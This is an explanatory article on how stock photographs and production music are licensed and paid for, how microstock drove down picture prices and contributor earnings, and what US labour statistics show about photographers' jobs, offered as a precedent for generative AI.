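# What stock photography and production music show about AI and creative jobs

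## How stock photographs and production music are licensed and paid for

A stock photograph is a ready-made picture that a library licenses to many buyers, whereas a commissioned photograph is one that a client hires a photographer to take. Production music, also called library music, consists of finished tracks licensed in the same way for film, television, advertising and online video. In both trades the library holds a large catalogue, finds the customers and keeps part of each sale. The photographers, illustrators and composers who supply the files are called contributors. They mostly work on speculation, making work that nobody has ordered, and most pictures never sell. The trade analyst Pickerell, in *Stock Photography* (2015), recalled that even in the 1990s, when supply was short, many photographers were lucky to license 1 per cent of what they produced.

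Picture buyers include graphic designers, publishers, advertisers and small firms that need images for their websites. For music, Europe in Synch's *Country Profile Denmark* (2025) lists films, television series, advertisements and video games as typical uses, and Sound on Sound's *All About Library Music* adds corporate and wedding videos at the cheaper end. These buyers mostly want a substitute for commissioned work. According to Pickerell, a customer in the 1990s who found nothing suitable in stock usually had to hire a photographer, which cost more and took longer, so a decent stock price still looked like a bargain. Other customers could afford neither stock nor a photographer and did without.

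People cite stock photography and production music as precedents for generative AI because both markets sell digital files, which a library can copy at almost no cost and license to any number of buyers, and because both catalogues had grown enormous before image and music generators arrived. The match is not exact, because generators cut the cost of making the file. Digital cameras and online libraries made it cheaper to enter the market and reach buyers, but a person still had to take every picture.

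### Licences for pictures

The price of a rights-managed licence depends on how large the picture will appear, for how long and in which countries. Pickerell says sellers also estimated how much the buyer stood to gain. A picture on a national billboard could therefore cost many times what the same picture cost in a local newsletter.

With a royalty-free licence, the buyer pays once and may use the picture repeatedly. The name misleads many newcomers, since the licence is not free of charge and the photographer usually receives a royalty. Libraries first sold these pictures on CD-ROM, at a couple of hundred dollars for about 300 pictures, and later as single downloads that cost more for larger files. Microstock, the online trade in very cheap royalty-free pictures taken by amateurs and professionals, then lowered prices much further.

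A subscription is more a way of paying than a separate kind of license. The buyer pays a monthly fee for a set number of downloads, generally on royalty-free terms, so the price of one picture is the fee divided by that number.

Suppose a photographer uploads a picture of a market stall to Adobe Stock, and a café owner who pays for ten photos a month downloads it. The July 2026 version of Adobe's *Royalty rates for content* shows how the royalty is calculated for such a plan. The café owner pays $29.99 a month, so each photo counts as about $3.00, and the photographer receives 33 per cent of that, or $0.99. Adobe keeps the remaining $2 or so.

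If the café owner had used Shutterstock, a rival library, the photographer would have received between 15 and 40 per cent of the sale price, depending on which of six levels they had reached by selling images. Shutterstock's *Contributor Earnings Structure FAQ* gives the example of a plan of ten images for $49, or $4.90 an image. A contributor on the lowest level gets $0.74 of that and one on the highest gets $1.96. The contributor on the lowest level therefore earns less from this plan than from Adobe's, even though Adobe's is cheaper.

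Shutterstock works out the $4.90 per picture as if the customer used the whole allowance. A customer who downloads only two pictures still pays $49, but the contributors' percentage applies to $9.80. At the lowest level they would receive $1.47 between them, or 3 per cent of what the customer spent. The percentage in a contributor's contract can overstate the contributors' share of the money that comes in.

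Royalties are lower on large subscription plans. Shutterstock explains in *Why am I still seeing $0.10 earnings at higher levels?* that some large subscribers pay as little as $0.20 to $0.30 a download, and that it raises any royalty below $0.10 to that minimum. Adobe's minimum royalty on subscriptions of 350 or more items a month is $0.33 to $0.38, depending on how many licences the contributor has sold. The same photograph might therefore earn ten cents or nearly two dollars for a very similar use, and the photographer doesn't choose the buyer's plan.

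Shutterstock also resets every contributor's level to the lowest each January. Before June 2020, it based levels on lifetime earnings. As PetaPixel's *Shutterstock Unveiled a New Royalty Structure, and Photographers are Furious* (2020) pointed out, the change cut the income of long-standing contributors whose older pictures no longer sold much, while newcomers with timely pictures could move up faster than before.

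### Fees and royalties for music

Martin Dobson of the library Ninja Tune Production Music told PRS for Music, the British society that collects composers' royalties, that production music is "much like stock photos." Anyone can license a track at a fixed price without asking for approval, and a track by a well-known artist costs the same as one by an unknown composer.

Stock photographs and production music are less alike in how they are paid for, because a track can earn twice from one use. The maker of a film or programme pays an upfront synchronisation fee to set the music to moving pictures. When a channel then broadcasts the programme, or a service streams it, a rights society collects a performance royalty. PRS for Music's *What is the difference between PRS and MCPS?* explains that in Britain, MCPS collects when music is copied into programmes and recordings, and PRS collects when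 it is broadcast, streamed or played in public.

A buyout replaces some or all of these fees and royalties with a single payment to the composer. In the usual American form, which Sound on Sound describes, the library pays perhaps $1,000 or more for a track and keeps all the synchronisation fees, while the composer still collects the writer's share of broadcast royalties. In a harsher form, the composer gives up the broadcast royalties too, and some subscription services built their business on such deals.

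"Royalty-free" is also used loosely in production music. Strictly, it means that one licence allows repeated use, as with pictures, but Sound on Sound notes that composers apply it to any online library that sells to the general public, whatever its licence terms.

British libraries in the MCPS scheme charge by use, much as rights-managed picture libraries do. On PRS for Music's *2025 Rate card* (2025), the same thirty seconds of music could cost £8,600 in an advertisement for all media worldwide or £50 in a video on a company's internal network. On APRA AMCOS's *Australia Production Music Rate Card* (2026), the price also depends on territory. Thirty seconds in a free-to-air television advertisement cost A$144.10 for regional broadcast and A$774.40 for the whole country.

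Suppose a company making a documentary for Channel 4 lays a minute of library music under an interview. PRS for Music's *Independent Production Companies (IPC) licence* sets the 2026 fee at £35 for a thirty-second cue or £70 for a whole track, which covers worldwide use in nearly all media forever. The company would pay £70 for its minute of music. A minute of commercially released music would cost it £386 in licence fees and cover only two broadcasts. Library music in television programmes has become much cheaper since the year to March 2025, when the rate card listed £101 for a cue and £214 for a track.

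The £70 goes to the library through MCPS, and the traditional British contract gives the composer half, or £35. Some libraries now keep as much as 75 per cent, which would leave the composer £17.50. A composer who had accepted a buyout would get none of the £70.

The production company then fills in a cue sheet, a list of every piece of music in the programme with its writer, publisher and duration. Rights societies work from these lists. PRS for Music's *TV royalties* describes how the society turns a broadcaster's annual licence fee into a rate per minute. It counts the minutes of music a channel plays, with minutes in the early evening and the last hour before midnight counted double and those from 6pm to 11pm counted triple, then divides the channel's money by the weighted total. In a PRS for Music example, a channel with £10,000 to distribute plays 400 minutes of music off-peak, 300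 in the middle band and 300 at peak. That makes 400 + 600 + 900 = 1,900 points, worth £5.26 each, so a minute at peak earns three points, or £15.78. If the channel played twice as many minutes in every band for the same annual fee, each minute would earn half as much.

Actual rates vary widely with the time of broadcast and the type of use. *TV channels*, from the Danish rights society Koda, values a minute on the channel DR1 at DKK 97.66 in the morning and DKK 585.95 in the middle of the evening. Music in advertisements earns half the normal rate because it plays so often, and music in a channel's own trailers earns a tenth. If DR1 bought the documentary and showed it at eight in the evening, a composer with half the rights would be due about DKK 293 for a minute of music, or a little over £30 at recent exchange rates. One evening showing in a small country would then roughly match the composer's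 half of the £70 synchronisation fee. That fee covers the programme permanently, but a repeat would bring another royalty payment. *What is library music/production music?*, from the Production Music Association, an American trade body, warns composers that payment for a use can take two or even three years.

Whether a buyout is a good bargain depends on these proportions. A composer who would otherwise receive half the synchronisation fees is better off taking a $1,000 buyout if they expect the track to earn less than $2,000 in those fees. Sound on Sound similarly advises that composers lose little by selling their synchronisation fees when a library places music cheaply in big television shows, because those fees are small. Music for film trailers, however, can earn 90 per cent of its income from them.

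### From one sale to a year's income

Four numbers determine what a contributor earns in a year:

income = files offered × sales per file × price per sale × contributor's share

The result is income before costs, so a photographer still has to subtract the cost of models, travel and equipment. For composers, "price" has to include performance royalties as well as synchronisation fees. The formula does not fit composers who sell by full buyout, because their income is the number of tracks accepted times the payment for each.

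*Shutterstock Reduces Royalty Rates Dramatically*, an article in Pickerell's newsletter Selling Stock, reports that Shutterstock had over a million contributors and about 188 million downloads a year around the time of the 2020 change. The average contributor had some 350 images and 15.6 downloads a month, or roughly one download a year for every two images. That contributor would have made about $19 in the year if every download had paid the ten-cent minimum, and about $138 if every download had come from the $49 plan at the lowest level.

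Sales per file is the number that contributors control least, because it equals the library's total downloads divided by its total files. Every new upload, whoever makes it, adds to the number of files, so contributors' incomes can fall even while the library's sales are growing quickly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 100 | 400 |
| Files per contributor | 100 | 150 |
| Total downloads a year | 30,000 ÷ 3 = 10,000 | 30,000 |
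| Sales per file | 1 | 0.5 |
| Price per sale | $10 | $5 |
| Library's total sales | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Contributor's share | 30% | 30% |
| Income per contributor | $300 | $112.50 |

Downloads have tripled, and the library's revenue has risen by half. The total paid to contributors has also risen, from $30,000 to $45,000. Yet each contributor earns 62.5 per cent less, even though each has produced 50 per cent more files and the library has not cut anyone's percentage.

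Two terms from economics help explain why prices fall in such a market and whether total revenue falls with them. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. For a file that already exists it is close to zero, however much the photo shoot or studio session cost, so a library can profit from a sale at twenty cents. Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. If a price drops from $10 to $9 and purchases go from 100 to 120, the elasticity is 2 and revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,080. If purchases reach only 105, the elasticity is 0.5 and revenue falls to $945. A small price cut raises revenue only if the elasticity is above 1. If the price halves, purchases have to double to keep revenue the same. In the invented library they tripled, though the price cut may not have caused the whole increase, since demand for pictures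 may have been growing anyway.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Contributors can still do well when prices fall if sales per file rise enough to make up for it. Earnings per person can also fall without any drop in price, because more contributors share the same buyers. In explaining its 2020 rates, Shutterstock attributed lower prices, and free content on some platforms, to the growing supply of content.

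Neither outcome shows whether fewer people are working. The number of contributors quadruples in the table, but a market can gain thousands of part-timers while the people who once made a living from it leave. Pickerell observed that many of the newcomers to stock photography lived mainly on other income.

Displacement is the loss of paid work to a cheaper source of supply, as distinct from lower pay for the same work. The contributor whose income drops to $112.50 is paid less but still has the work. A photographer whose client cancels a shoot after finding a three-dollar picture has been displaced, but the library's accounts do not record the loss. Not every cheap download replaces a commission, because the café owner might otherwise have had no picture. Download figures alone are not enough to separate these cases, which is a large part of why the effect on jobs is harder to establish than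 the effect on prices.

Income concentration is the share of total earnings that goes to the highest earners. If four of the 400 contributors in the table took half of the $45,000, they would make $5,625 each and the other 396 would make about $57 each, but the average would still be $112.50. In 2020, Selling Stock warned that Shutterstock's new rates would probably reduce the average contributor's income and benefit a very small number of suppliers with huge collections, such as Rawpixel, which had more than a million images on the site.

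## Microstock and the fall in photo prices

In the early 1990s, a business that needed a photograph could hire a photographer or license a picture from an agency. Either usually cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, according to Shutterstock's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2012), which the company filed before going public. By 2012 Shutterstock was taking in an average of $2.23 per download. Prices fell unevenly in between. Royalty-free discs lowered them in the 1990s, agencies raised them again around 2001, and online libraries full of amateurs' pictures then undercut the agencies.

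### Discs, then a price rise

PhotoDisc, which opened in Seattle in 1991, was an early publisher of royalty-free discs. The 300 pictures on an early disc cost less than a dollar each, but Pickerell recalled that most buyers found only a few suitable pictures on any disc and so kept buying more. A designer who used four pictures from a $200 disc had paid $50 for each, still far below a typical rights-managed fee.

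Publishers later put only about 50 pictures on a disc and charged the same price. As internet connections improved, they sold single pictures online, and strong demand let them keep raising prices. By about 2001 growth had stalled. Getty Images, which had absorbed PhotoDisc and become the largest agency, responded by raising its average royalty-free price from about $95 to $240 over roughly two years. Many graphic designers who had relied on these pictures for small jobs could no longer afford them.

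### iStockphoto and Shutterstock

Bruce Livingstone started iStockphoto in Calgary in May 2000 as a website where designers could swap pictures for free. Bandwidth was expensive, and some members uploaded a great deal while others only downloaded, so Livingstone introduced a small charge that covered the bills and paid something to members whose pictures were popular. The charge was still $1 a picture throughout 2005, according to Pickerell's *Getty Moves To Micropayments* (2006). Larger files then went up to $5, $10 and $40 for the very largest. O'Reilly's *Microstock Library Links* gives a slightly different price range for these years, $1 to $15.

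Jon Oringer founded Shutterstock in July 2003, uploaded the first 30,000 photographs and sold them by subscription. The most popular plan allowed 25 downloads a day, and by 2012 it cost $249 a month. A customer who downloaded all 25 every day for 30 days paid 33 cents a picture, and one who downloaded 100 in the month paid $2.49 a picture. Subscribers could also download five candidates for a brochure and use only one, at no extra cost.

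These sites could charge so little partly because their suppliers had few costs to recover. Digital cameras removed the cost of film and processing. The sites also let anyone submit pictures for review through an online form, whereas film agencies had signed up photographers one at a time. Grant Faint, commenting on an article in Pickerell's newsletter, remembered joining The Image Bank in 1985 as its photographer number 564. At the end of 2007 iStockphoto was receiving about 45,000 pictures a week from more than 48,000 people, according to Getty Images' *Form 10-K* for that year. Getty's own creative collections accepted about 600,000 new pictures in all of 2007. At its year-end rate, iStockphoto received that many in a little over three months, though it did not accept them all.

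Many of the early suppliers were graphic designers, who also bought pictures for their work. They knew which subjects were hard to find and which words other designers would type into a search box. Pickerell pointed out that they often had pictures left over from jobs that clients had already paid for. To sell one of those for a dollar, a designer only had to add keywords and upload it. Professional stock photographers had to earn back what they spent on models and travel, while amateurs who lived on other income did not.

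The low prices brought in new customers. Getty said that microstock had attracted many small and home offices that it believed had not licensed pictures before. Shutterstock had more than 550,000 paying customers in 2011, and they spent an average of about $220 each that year, less than the price of one royalty-free picture from Getty a decade earlier. More customers attracted more contributors, and the larger library attracted more customers. But the library grew faster than sales. Shutterstock's downloads per picture fell from about nine in 2007 to about three in 2011, based on the size of its collection at the end of each year.

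### Why the agencies expected a separate market

Getty bought iStockphoto on 9 February 2006 for $50 million in cash, a high price for a company whose 2005 revenue industry sources put at $5 million to $8 million. Management still valued the conventional business far more highly. Getty had spent $167 million in cash on Digital Vision, a conventional royalty-free library, in April 2005, and it spent $135 million on another, Stockbyte, two months after the iStockphoto deal.

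At the time, many people in the trade argued that customers paying $1 a picture would never have paid $200, so microstock revenue would come on top of existing sales. Pickerell disputed this the day after the purchase. He remembered the same argument about PhotoDisc 15 years earlier, when people said royalty-free discs would serve only buyers who could never afford rights-managed pictures. The disc publishers then improved their pictures and marketed them to rights-managed buyers, many of whom switched. Prices eventually rose again, but by then the agencies had lost much of their higher-priced business. He also warned that if designers could buy from one another for a dollar, they would need fewer pictures from professionals.

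In his 2015 history, Pickerell gave Getty part of the blame. He argued that its price rise after 2001 drove designers away, and that its purchase of iStockphoto gave microstock credibility and an advertising budget. Because iStockphoto opened in May 2000, before Getty raised its prices, the price rise cannot explain how microstock began, but it could help explain why so many designers went there afterwards.

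Pickerell had become more forgiving by 2019, arguing in *In Defense Of Getty* that nobody could have stopped the internet, better cameras, amateur photographers and Shutterstock's low prices from ending the trade for professionals. Most customers wanted a reasonably good picture that illustrated their point. Very few needed the best picture ever taken of a subject, and the few who needed one nobody else had used could commission it. The agencies had been charging for quality and rarity that most customers didn't need.

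Both of Pickerell's accounts may be right. Getty's mistakes probably affected which company won the customers, while prices would have fallen whatever it did.

### How the old prices ended

Getty spent several years trying to raise microstock prices. iStockphoto increased its prices by 30 to 35 per cent in January 2008. *Revenue Analysis* (Pickerell, 2008) estimates that revenue rose from $23.6 million in the last quarter of 2007 to $30.7 million in the first quarter of 2008, while downloads grew only from 5.2 million to 5.3 million. Most customers paid the higher prices in the short run, so the increase was profitable, but download growth, which had been 8 to 21 per cent a quarter, almost stopped.

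Pickerell estimated that by 2010 iStockphoto was earning $350 million to $375 million from more than 25 million downloads, or roughly $14 a picture. Shutterstock, which offered many of the same pictures, averaged $1.88 that year. After Getty cut contributors' royalties in 2011, some of the designers who both supplied and bought pictures began buying elsewhere. By 2014 iStockphoto's revenue had fallen to about $220 million, on Pickerell's figures, and Getty introduced subscriptions and prices close to Shutterstock's. Pickerell says that in about 2015 Getty also set out to match Shutterstock's prices for its more expensive creative collection.

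Getty then gave up rights-managed licences for creative images. These licences had brought in 40 per cent of its revenue in 2006, or about $320 million. In November 2019 it announced that it would stop selling them for single images by the end of January 2020 and retire them completely by that November, according to PetaPixel's *Getty Images is Going All Royalty Free, and That Sucks for Photographers* (2019). Editorial images kept their rights-managed licences. Getty said that customers in digital marketing reuse pictures and want flexibility, and that the old licences made it less competitive. Australian Photography's *Getty to phase out rights-managed images in favour of royalty-free content* noted that Getty had not published the research behind this. A picture for a national billboard no longer cost more than the same file for a local newsletter, and The Travel Vertical reported prices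 for a single picture from $50 for the smallest file to $575 for a large one.

Other libraries charged nothing. One, stock.xchng, opened in 2001 and had more than 400,000 free pictures by 2009, when Getty bought its parent company, Jupiterimages. Unsplash, which started in 2013 and which Getty bought in 2021, lets anyone use its photographs for free, including in advertisements. Paid libraries therefore sell legal protection along with the picture. Shutterstock told investors that it checked every image's licence, unlike most free sites, and would cover up to $10,000 of a customer's legal costs or damages. A café owner worried that someone recognisable in a photograph might complain could well pay three dollars for that protection.

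The table also includes average prices at Alamy, a British library that sold mainly at traditional prices, taken from Selling Stock's *Alamy Reports 2007 Results*. Unlike list prices, these averages reflect what customers paid.

| Date | What the customer bought | Price per picture | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Royalty-free disc of 300 pictures | Under $1 | Disc price shared across all 300, Pickerell |
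| About 2001 | Getty royalty-free picture | $95 | Average, Pickerell |
| About 2003 | Getty royalty-free picture | $240 | Average, Pickerell |
| 2005 | iStockphoto picture | $1 | List price, Pickerell |
| Mid-2000s | iStockphoto picture, by size | $1 to $15 | List price, O'Reilly |
| Mid-2000s onwards | Microstock sites generally | $0.20 to $10 | Usual range |
| 2007 | Alamy rights-managed picture, commercial use | $350 | Average, Selling Stock |
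| 2007 | Alamy royalty-free picture | $221 | Average, Selling Stock |
| 2007 | iStockphoto picture | About $4 | Revenue divided by downloads, Pickerell |
| 2007 | Shutterstock picture | $1.33 | Average, Shutterstock |
| 2010 | iStockphoto picture | About $14 | Rough estimate from Pickerell's figures |
| 2012 | Shutterstock picture | $2.23 | Average, Shutterstock |
| Late 2019 | Getty royalty-free picture, by size | $50 to $575 | List price, The Travel Vertical |
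| 2021 | Unsplash picture | Free | List price |

Shutterstock's average price rose between 2007 and 2012, even though its library grew from 2.6 million pictures to 23.3 million. More customers were choosing small packages, which cost more per picture than a subscription. Much of the fall in what buyers paid in these years came from customers switching from libraries that charged hundreds of dollars to ones that charged a few dollars.

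### Did new buyers make up for lower prices?

Most microstock downloads cannot have replaced a traditional sale. iStockphoto had 17.75 million downloads in 2007, while Getty's premium collections licensed fewer than 2 million pictures. The people who called microstock a new market were therefore right about most of its downloads.

A small number of lost sales could still have cancelled out the revenue from microstock, because each was worth much more than a download. At the 2007 averages, a $221 royalty-free licence brought in as much as 55 iStockphoto downloads. If one in every 55 downloads had replaced such a licence, iStockphoto would have added nothing to the trade's total revenue. That would have meant about 325,000 lost sales over the year, roughly a sixth of the number of pictures that Getty's premium collections licensed.

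Getty's accounts suggest that it lost more than it gained in 2007. Its revenue rose by $51 million to $857.6 million, but exchange rates contributed about $36 million of that and newly bought companies about $40 million. Without them, revenue would have fallen by about $25 million even though iStockphoto was growing quickly, so the rest of Getty's existing business must have lost about $25 million more than iStockphoto added. Getty said that microstock had reduced its sales of traditional creative pictures. These are the most reliable figures available because they come from a public company's annual report. But they cover only one seller, and some of its lost customers may have gone to rival microstock sites, whose revenue Getty's accounts would not show.

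The later evidence is weaker because Getty became a private company in 2008, and most of the figures for iStockphoto after that are Pickerell's estimates. Even for 2008, an iStockphoto spokesperson told him that many of his numbers were wrong "by very large margins", but would not supply better ones. His revenue total for 2007, $71.75 million, was close to the $71.9 million that the company disclosed (Stern, 2008, *iStockphoto Reveals Contributor Earnings*).

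With that caution, the estimates for 2010 to 2014 suggest that little of Shutterstock's growth came from new buyers. Its revenue grew by about $245 million, while iStockphoto's fell by $130 million to $155 million. Pickerell also thought that much of the $60 million Shutterstock earned from large corporate accounts in 2014 had once gone to Getty's premium side. If all of it had, only $30 million to $55 million of Shutterstock's growth could have come from customers who were new to the market or had switched from smaller rivals. Shutterstock's customer numbers rose by 71 per cent in 2011 alone, but some of those customers may already have been buying pictures elsewhere.

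A comparison over a longer period gives more support to the idea that the market grew. Getty's rights-managed and royalty-free pictures earned about $630 million in 2006, and Pickerell says its creative revenue had more than halved by 2015, a loss of over $300 million a year. Shutterstock and iStockphoto together earned about $550 million in 2014, up from a small fraction of that in 2006. Microstock therefore gained more than Getty lost, but other agencies also lost customers, so total revenue may have been roughly level. That fits Pickerell's judgement that more people were using pictures but falling prices had left little growth in revenue.

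Estimates of the whole market are even less certain. The blogger Thomas Hawk passed on trade figures for 2005 of $735 million for Getty, $228 million for Corbis and $124 million for Jupiterimages, or nearly $1.1 billion for the three largest agencies. Getty's figure is very close to its published accounts. The Jupiterimages figure probably includes its parent company's other business, because *Jupitermedia Revs Rise In Q4* (Pickerell, 2008) reports that the picture division earned only $106.6 million the following year.

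For its share offering, Shutterstock commissioned an estimate from the consultancy L.E.K., which valued the market at about $4 billion in 2011 and predicted $6 billion by 2016. Traditional stock photography made up $2.3 billion of the 2011 total, and L.E.K. expected it to hold steady. The rest included microstock photographs, video, illustrations, templates and fonts. Shutterstock had an interest in presenting the market as large and growing to investors. The forecast of stable traditional sales is also hard to reconcile with Pickerell's report that Getty, the largest traditional seller, lost more than half its creative revenue by 2015. Because the estimate begins in 2011, it doesn't show how microstock had already affected the total.

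Getty's revenue gives a rough sense of how little stock photo revenue grew. It rose from $857.6 million in 2007 to $917 million in 2023, the year after image generators became widely available, while American consumer prices rose by nearly half.

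## Photographers' earnings and jobs

In the mid-2000s Shutterstock paid photographers 25 cents each time a subscriber downloaded one of their pictures, or 30 cents once their total earnings had passed $500. iStockphoto paid a base commission of 20 per cent on pictures priced at $1 to $15, or 20 cents to $3 a sale. Dreamstime, a smaller site, paid at least half the price, according to O'Reilly.

Shutterstock's rates had barely changed by early 2020, though American consumer prices had risen by about a third in the meantime. Fstoppers reported that photographers who had earned $500 got 33 cents for a subscription download. The top rate was 38 cents, for those who had earned $10,000. Sales outside the subscription plans paid more, up to $2.85 each for the most established contributors.

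### The 2020 pay change

On 1 June 2020 Shutterstock stopped paying photographers fixed fees and began paying them 15 to 40 per cent of the price, with a minimum of ten cents. The table applies the old and new rates to the subscription plans on sale at the time, as listed by Selling Stock. The price per download is based on Shutterstock's assumption that the customer uses the whole allowance.

| Plan | Price per download | Old fee | New pay, lowest level | New pay, highest level |
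|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 images for $199 | $0.27 | $0.25 to $0.38 | $0.10 | $0.11 |
| 350 images for $169 | $0.48 | $0.25 to $0.38 | $0.10 | $0.19 |
| 50 images for $99 | $1.98 | $0.25 to $0.38 | $0.30 | $0.79 |

Pay from the two large plans fell for everybody, including the biggest sellers, but a beginner gained five cents on the small plan. Inside Imaging's *Shutterstock shares middle finger with contributors* described photographers receiving ten cents for downloads that used to pay 25 to 38 cents, which suggests that many of their sales came from the large plans.

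Under the old fees, Shutterstock would have paid out $285 on a $199 plan if a customer had used all 750 downloads and every picture had come from a top-rate contributor. The plan was profitable because most customers downloaded far less than they were entitled to. For a customer who downloaded 200 pictures, Shutterstock paid contributors between $50 and $76 under the old system and could pay as little as $20 under the new one.

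Contributors' rates also reset to the lowest level every year. They get 15 per cent on their first 100 image sales of the year, 20 per cent on the next 150 and 25 per cent on the 250 after that. The rate rises to 30 per cent after 500 sales, 35 per cent after 2,500 and 40 per cent after 25,000. Someone with about 187 downloads a year, the average in 2019, would get roughly 17 per cent overall, while someone with 15,600 would get about 34 per cent. Before the change, Shutterstock paid out an average of 28 per cent of its revenue. Selling Stock expected most contributors to lose 23 to 42 per cent of their income for the same number of downloads. Shutterstock said only that the new structure might "in some cases" pay less.

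### More files, less income per file

Rates per download explain only part of what happened to contributors, who also had to compete for buyers with far more people and pictures.

| | iStockphoto, 2007 | Shutterstock, early 2019 | Shutterstock, full year 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Over 48,000 | Over 650,000 | Over 1 million |
| Files in the library | No figure | About 260 million | 348 million (May 2020) |
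| Paid to contributors in a year | At least $14 million | About $160 million | $182 million |
| Average per contributor | About $300 | $250 | About $180 |
| Average per file | No figure | $0.63 | $0.52 |

The iStockphoto payout is calculated as 20 per cent of the company's 2007 revenue. That was the base commission, so the true figure was higher if some contributors were on better terms. The early 2019 column uses averages that Pickerell published that April, and the last column uses the royalty total in Selling Stock. Both Shutterstock contributor counts are minimums given as round numbers, so the jump between them may have taken longer than a few months. The $0.52 figure is slightly low because it is 2019 royalties divided by the size of the library in May 2020.

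Shutterstock's contributors earned little on average. When their combined earnings since the site opened passed $1 billion, there were more than a million of them, so that came to less than $1,000 each. Nearly a fifth of the money had come in 2019.

The growth of Shutterstock's library reduced what each picture earned. Shutterstock (2020) reported 46.6 million paid downloads in the second quarter of 2019, when it had 280 million images. A year later it had 340 million images and 44.0 million paid downloads, although revenue per download had risen from $3.44 to $3.61.

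A photographer with 1,000 typical images who uploaded nothing new that year would make 166 sales worth $572 in the first quarter and receive $160, at the average share of 28 per cent. In the second quarter, the same images would make 129 sales worth $467, and the photographer would receive $131. The photographer's income would fall by 18 per cent even though the average price rose.

To keep their earnings level, they would have needed about 225 more pictures. One of the larger Shutterstock contributors told Pickerell that a picture cost about $15 to produce, so the new pictures would have cost nearly $3,400 and prevented a loss of about $118 a year.

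The later quarter fell in the first months of the pandemic, which may explain why downloads dropped. Even if downloads had stayed at 46.6 million, the 1,000 pictures would have sold only 137 times, so the larger library caused most of the decline in their sales. The dollar amounts are a little too high in both years because the totals include some video and music.

The change is much larger over a longer period. Shutterstock's downloads per picture fell from nine in 2007 to about half a download in 2019. Its average price more than doubled over that period, but yearly revenue per picture still fell from roughly $12 to about $2.

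### How unequally the money is spread

Neither Shutterstock nor Getty appears to publish how its payouts are divided among contributors, but the total limits how many people could have lived on them. Shutterstock paid out $182 million in 2019, enough to give $40,000 each to about 4,500 of its more than one million contributors worldwide if the rest had received nothing. Many contributors sell the same pictures through several libraries, so a few more could have reached $40,000 by combining their income from each.

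Pickerell described two contributors who did much better than average. One had about 2,000 images and made almost $2,700 in 2019. The other had over 12,000 images and made about $1,000 a month, or 66 times the average contributor's income. The second photographer had spent $15 on each picture, which would take 15 years to recover at about $1 a year per picture from Shutterstock. He also sold the images through several other libraries, and many dated from years when they had earned more, but he had decided he could no longer justify making new ones.

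At the other end, Pickerell guessed that 80 to 90 per cent of contributors had very small collections. Stock Performer, a company that tracks sales for contributors, reported in *Is AI Killing the Stock Industry?* in 2023 that 87 per cent of the files its customers had added to Adobe Stock since 2022 had not sold once, though some were only a few months old and would sell later. Its customers' files on Adobe Stock earned an average of 3.75 cents each a month, or 45 cents a year. People who pay for sales tracking are probably more serious about selling than the typical contributor, so the average across all contributors may be lower.

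Among photographers with ordinary jobs, by contrast, pay is about as unequal as it is among all workers. Data USA's *Photographers* gives a Gini coefficient of 0.471 for American photographers' wages in 2024, compared with 0.474 for all workers, on a scale from 0 (everyone earns the same) to 1 (one person earns everything). The gap between high and low hourly pay has also narrowed. In 2002 an employed photographer at the 90th percentile earned 3.4 times as much an hour as one at the 10th. In 2025 the ratio was about 3.0, based on the figures in O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*.

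### Photographers in the official statistics

The longest record of photography as an occupation is from the United States, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects three sets of figures. Its careers guide, the Occupational Outlook Handbook, totals all jobs, including self-employment. A survey of employers covers only photographers on a payroll and provides the pay figures. A household survey records the work people did in a particular week and counts each person once, in the job where they worked the most hours.

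| Year | All jobs (Handbook) | Self-employed | On a payroll | Median pay, payroll only | Main job (household survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | | | | $22,300 | 129,000 |
| 2002 | 130,000 | Over half | 63,140 | About $24,000 | 141,000 |
| 2004 | 129,000 | Over half | | | |
| 2006 | 122,000 | Over half | | $26,170 | |
| 2007 | | | 62,370 | About $27,700 | |
| 2010 | 139,500 | 63% | | $29,130 | |
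| 2016 | 147,300 | | | | |
| 2023 | | | 53,630 | $40,760 | |
| 2024 | 151,200 | 66% | | $42,520 | |
| 2025 | 145,000 | 67% | | $44,660 | 215,000 |

The Handbook totals for 2002 and 2004 come from copies on the education site Edinformatics, and the 2016 total comes from another copy, *Employment Outlook for Photographers*. The latest totals are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Photographers*, and the earliest household figures are from Nichols (2003), *Artist Employment, 2000-2002*.

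The Handbook total for photographers was about 12 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2002. Photographers' median pay doubled between 2000 and 2025 while consumer prices rose by nearly 90 per cent, so the typical employed photographer was slightly better off. Their median hourly wage was 86 per cent of the national median in both 2010 and 2024.

The number of photographers on a payroll did fall, by 15 per cent between 2002 and 2023. Almost all of that came after 2007.

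The household survey points to much faster growth, from 129,000 people in 2000 to about 215,000 in 2025. That is a rise of two thirds, compared with about a fifth for all American workers. The 2025 figure is the labour force in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*, minus the 6,000 who were unemployed.

Relying heavily on this would be a mistake. Nichols reported that the same survey's count for 2000 was 20,000 higher, at 149,000 photographers, under the older job categories. For 2025, the household count is 70,000 higher than the Handbook total, a bigger gap than any change in the Handbook total since 2002.

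The Bureau's projections have not been reliable for this occupation. It forecast 10 per cent growth in jobs from 2006 to 2016, but the actual rise was about 21 per cent. It forecast an 8 per cent fall from 2016 to 2026, but there were more jobs in 2024 than in 2016. In August 2025 it forecast 2 per cent growth over the following decade. In August 2026 it forecast a 1 per cent fall from 2025 to 2035 and said that AI images would partly replace stock photographs.

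### Is the fall in stock prices visible?

National figures for photographers' jobs and pay show no clear effect from microstock between 2002 and 2007. Those years are the best test because microstock was taking customers from the agencies and AI played no part. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* put the number of photographers on a payroll at 63,140, and the May 2007 edition put it at 62,370, a difference smaller than the surveys' margin of error. Median hourly pay rose by 15 per cent, about as much as consumer prices.

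These figures could hardly have shown the fall, though, because the pay data leave out the self-employed, and most people who sold stock photographs for a living worked for themselves.

Stock licensing was also a small part of the trade. Getty's annual creative revenue fell by more than $300 million between 2006 and 2015. If photographers had received a third of that money, a high share by Shutterstock's standards, they would have lost about $100 million a year, enough to pay 3,400 people the median wage of 2010. If all 3,400 had been American and had given up photography, the 2010 total of 139,500 jobs would have fallen by 2.5 per cent. The total changed by more than that between 2024 and 2025.

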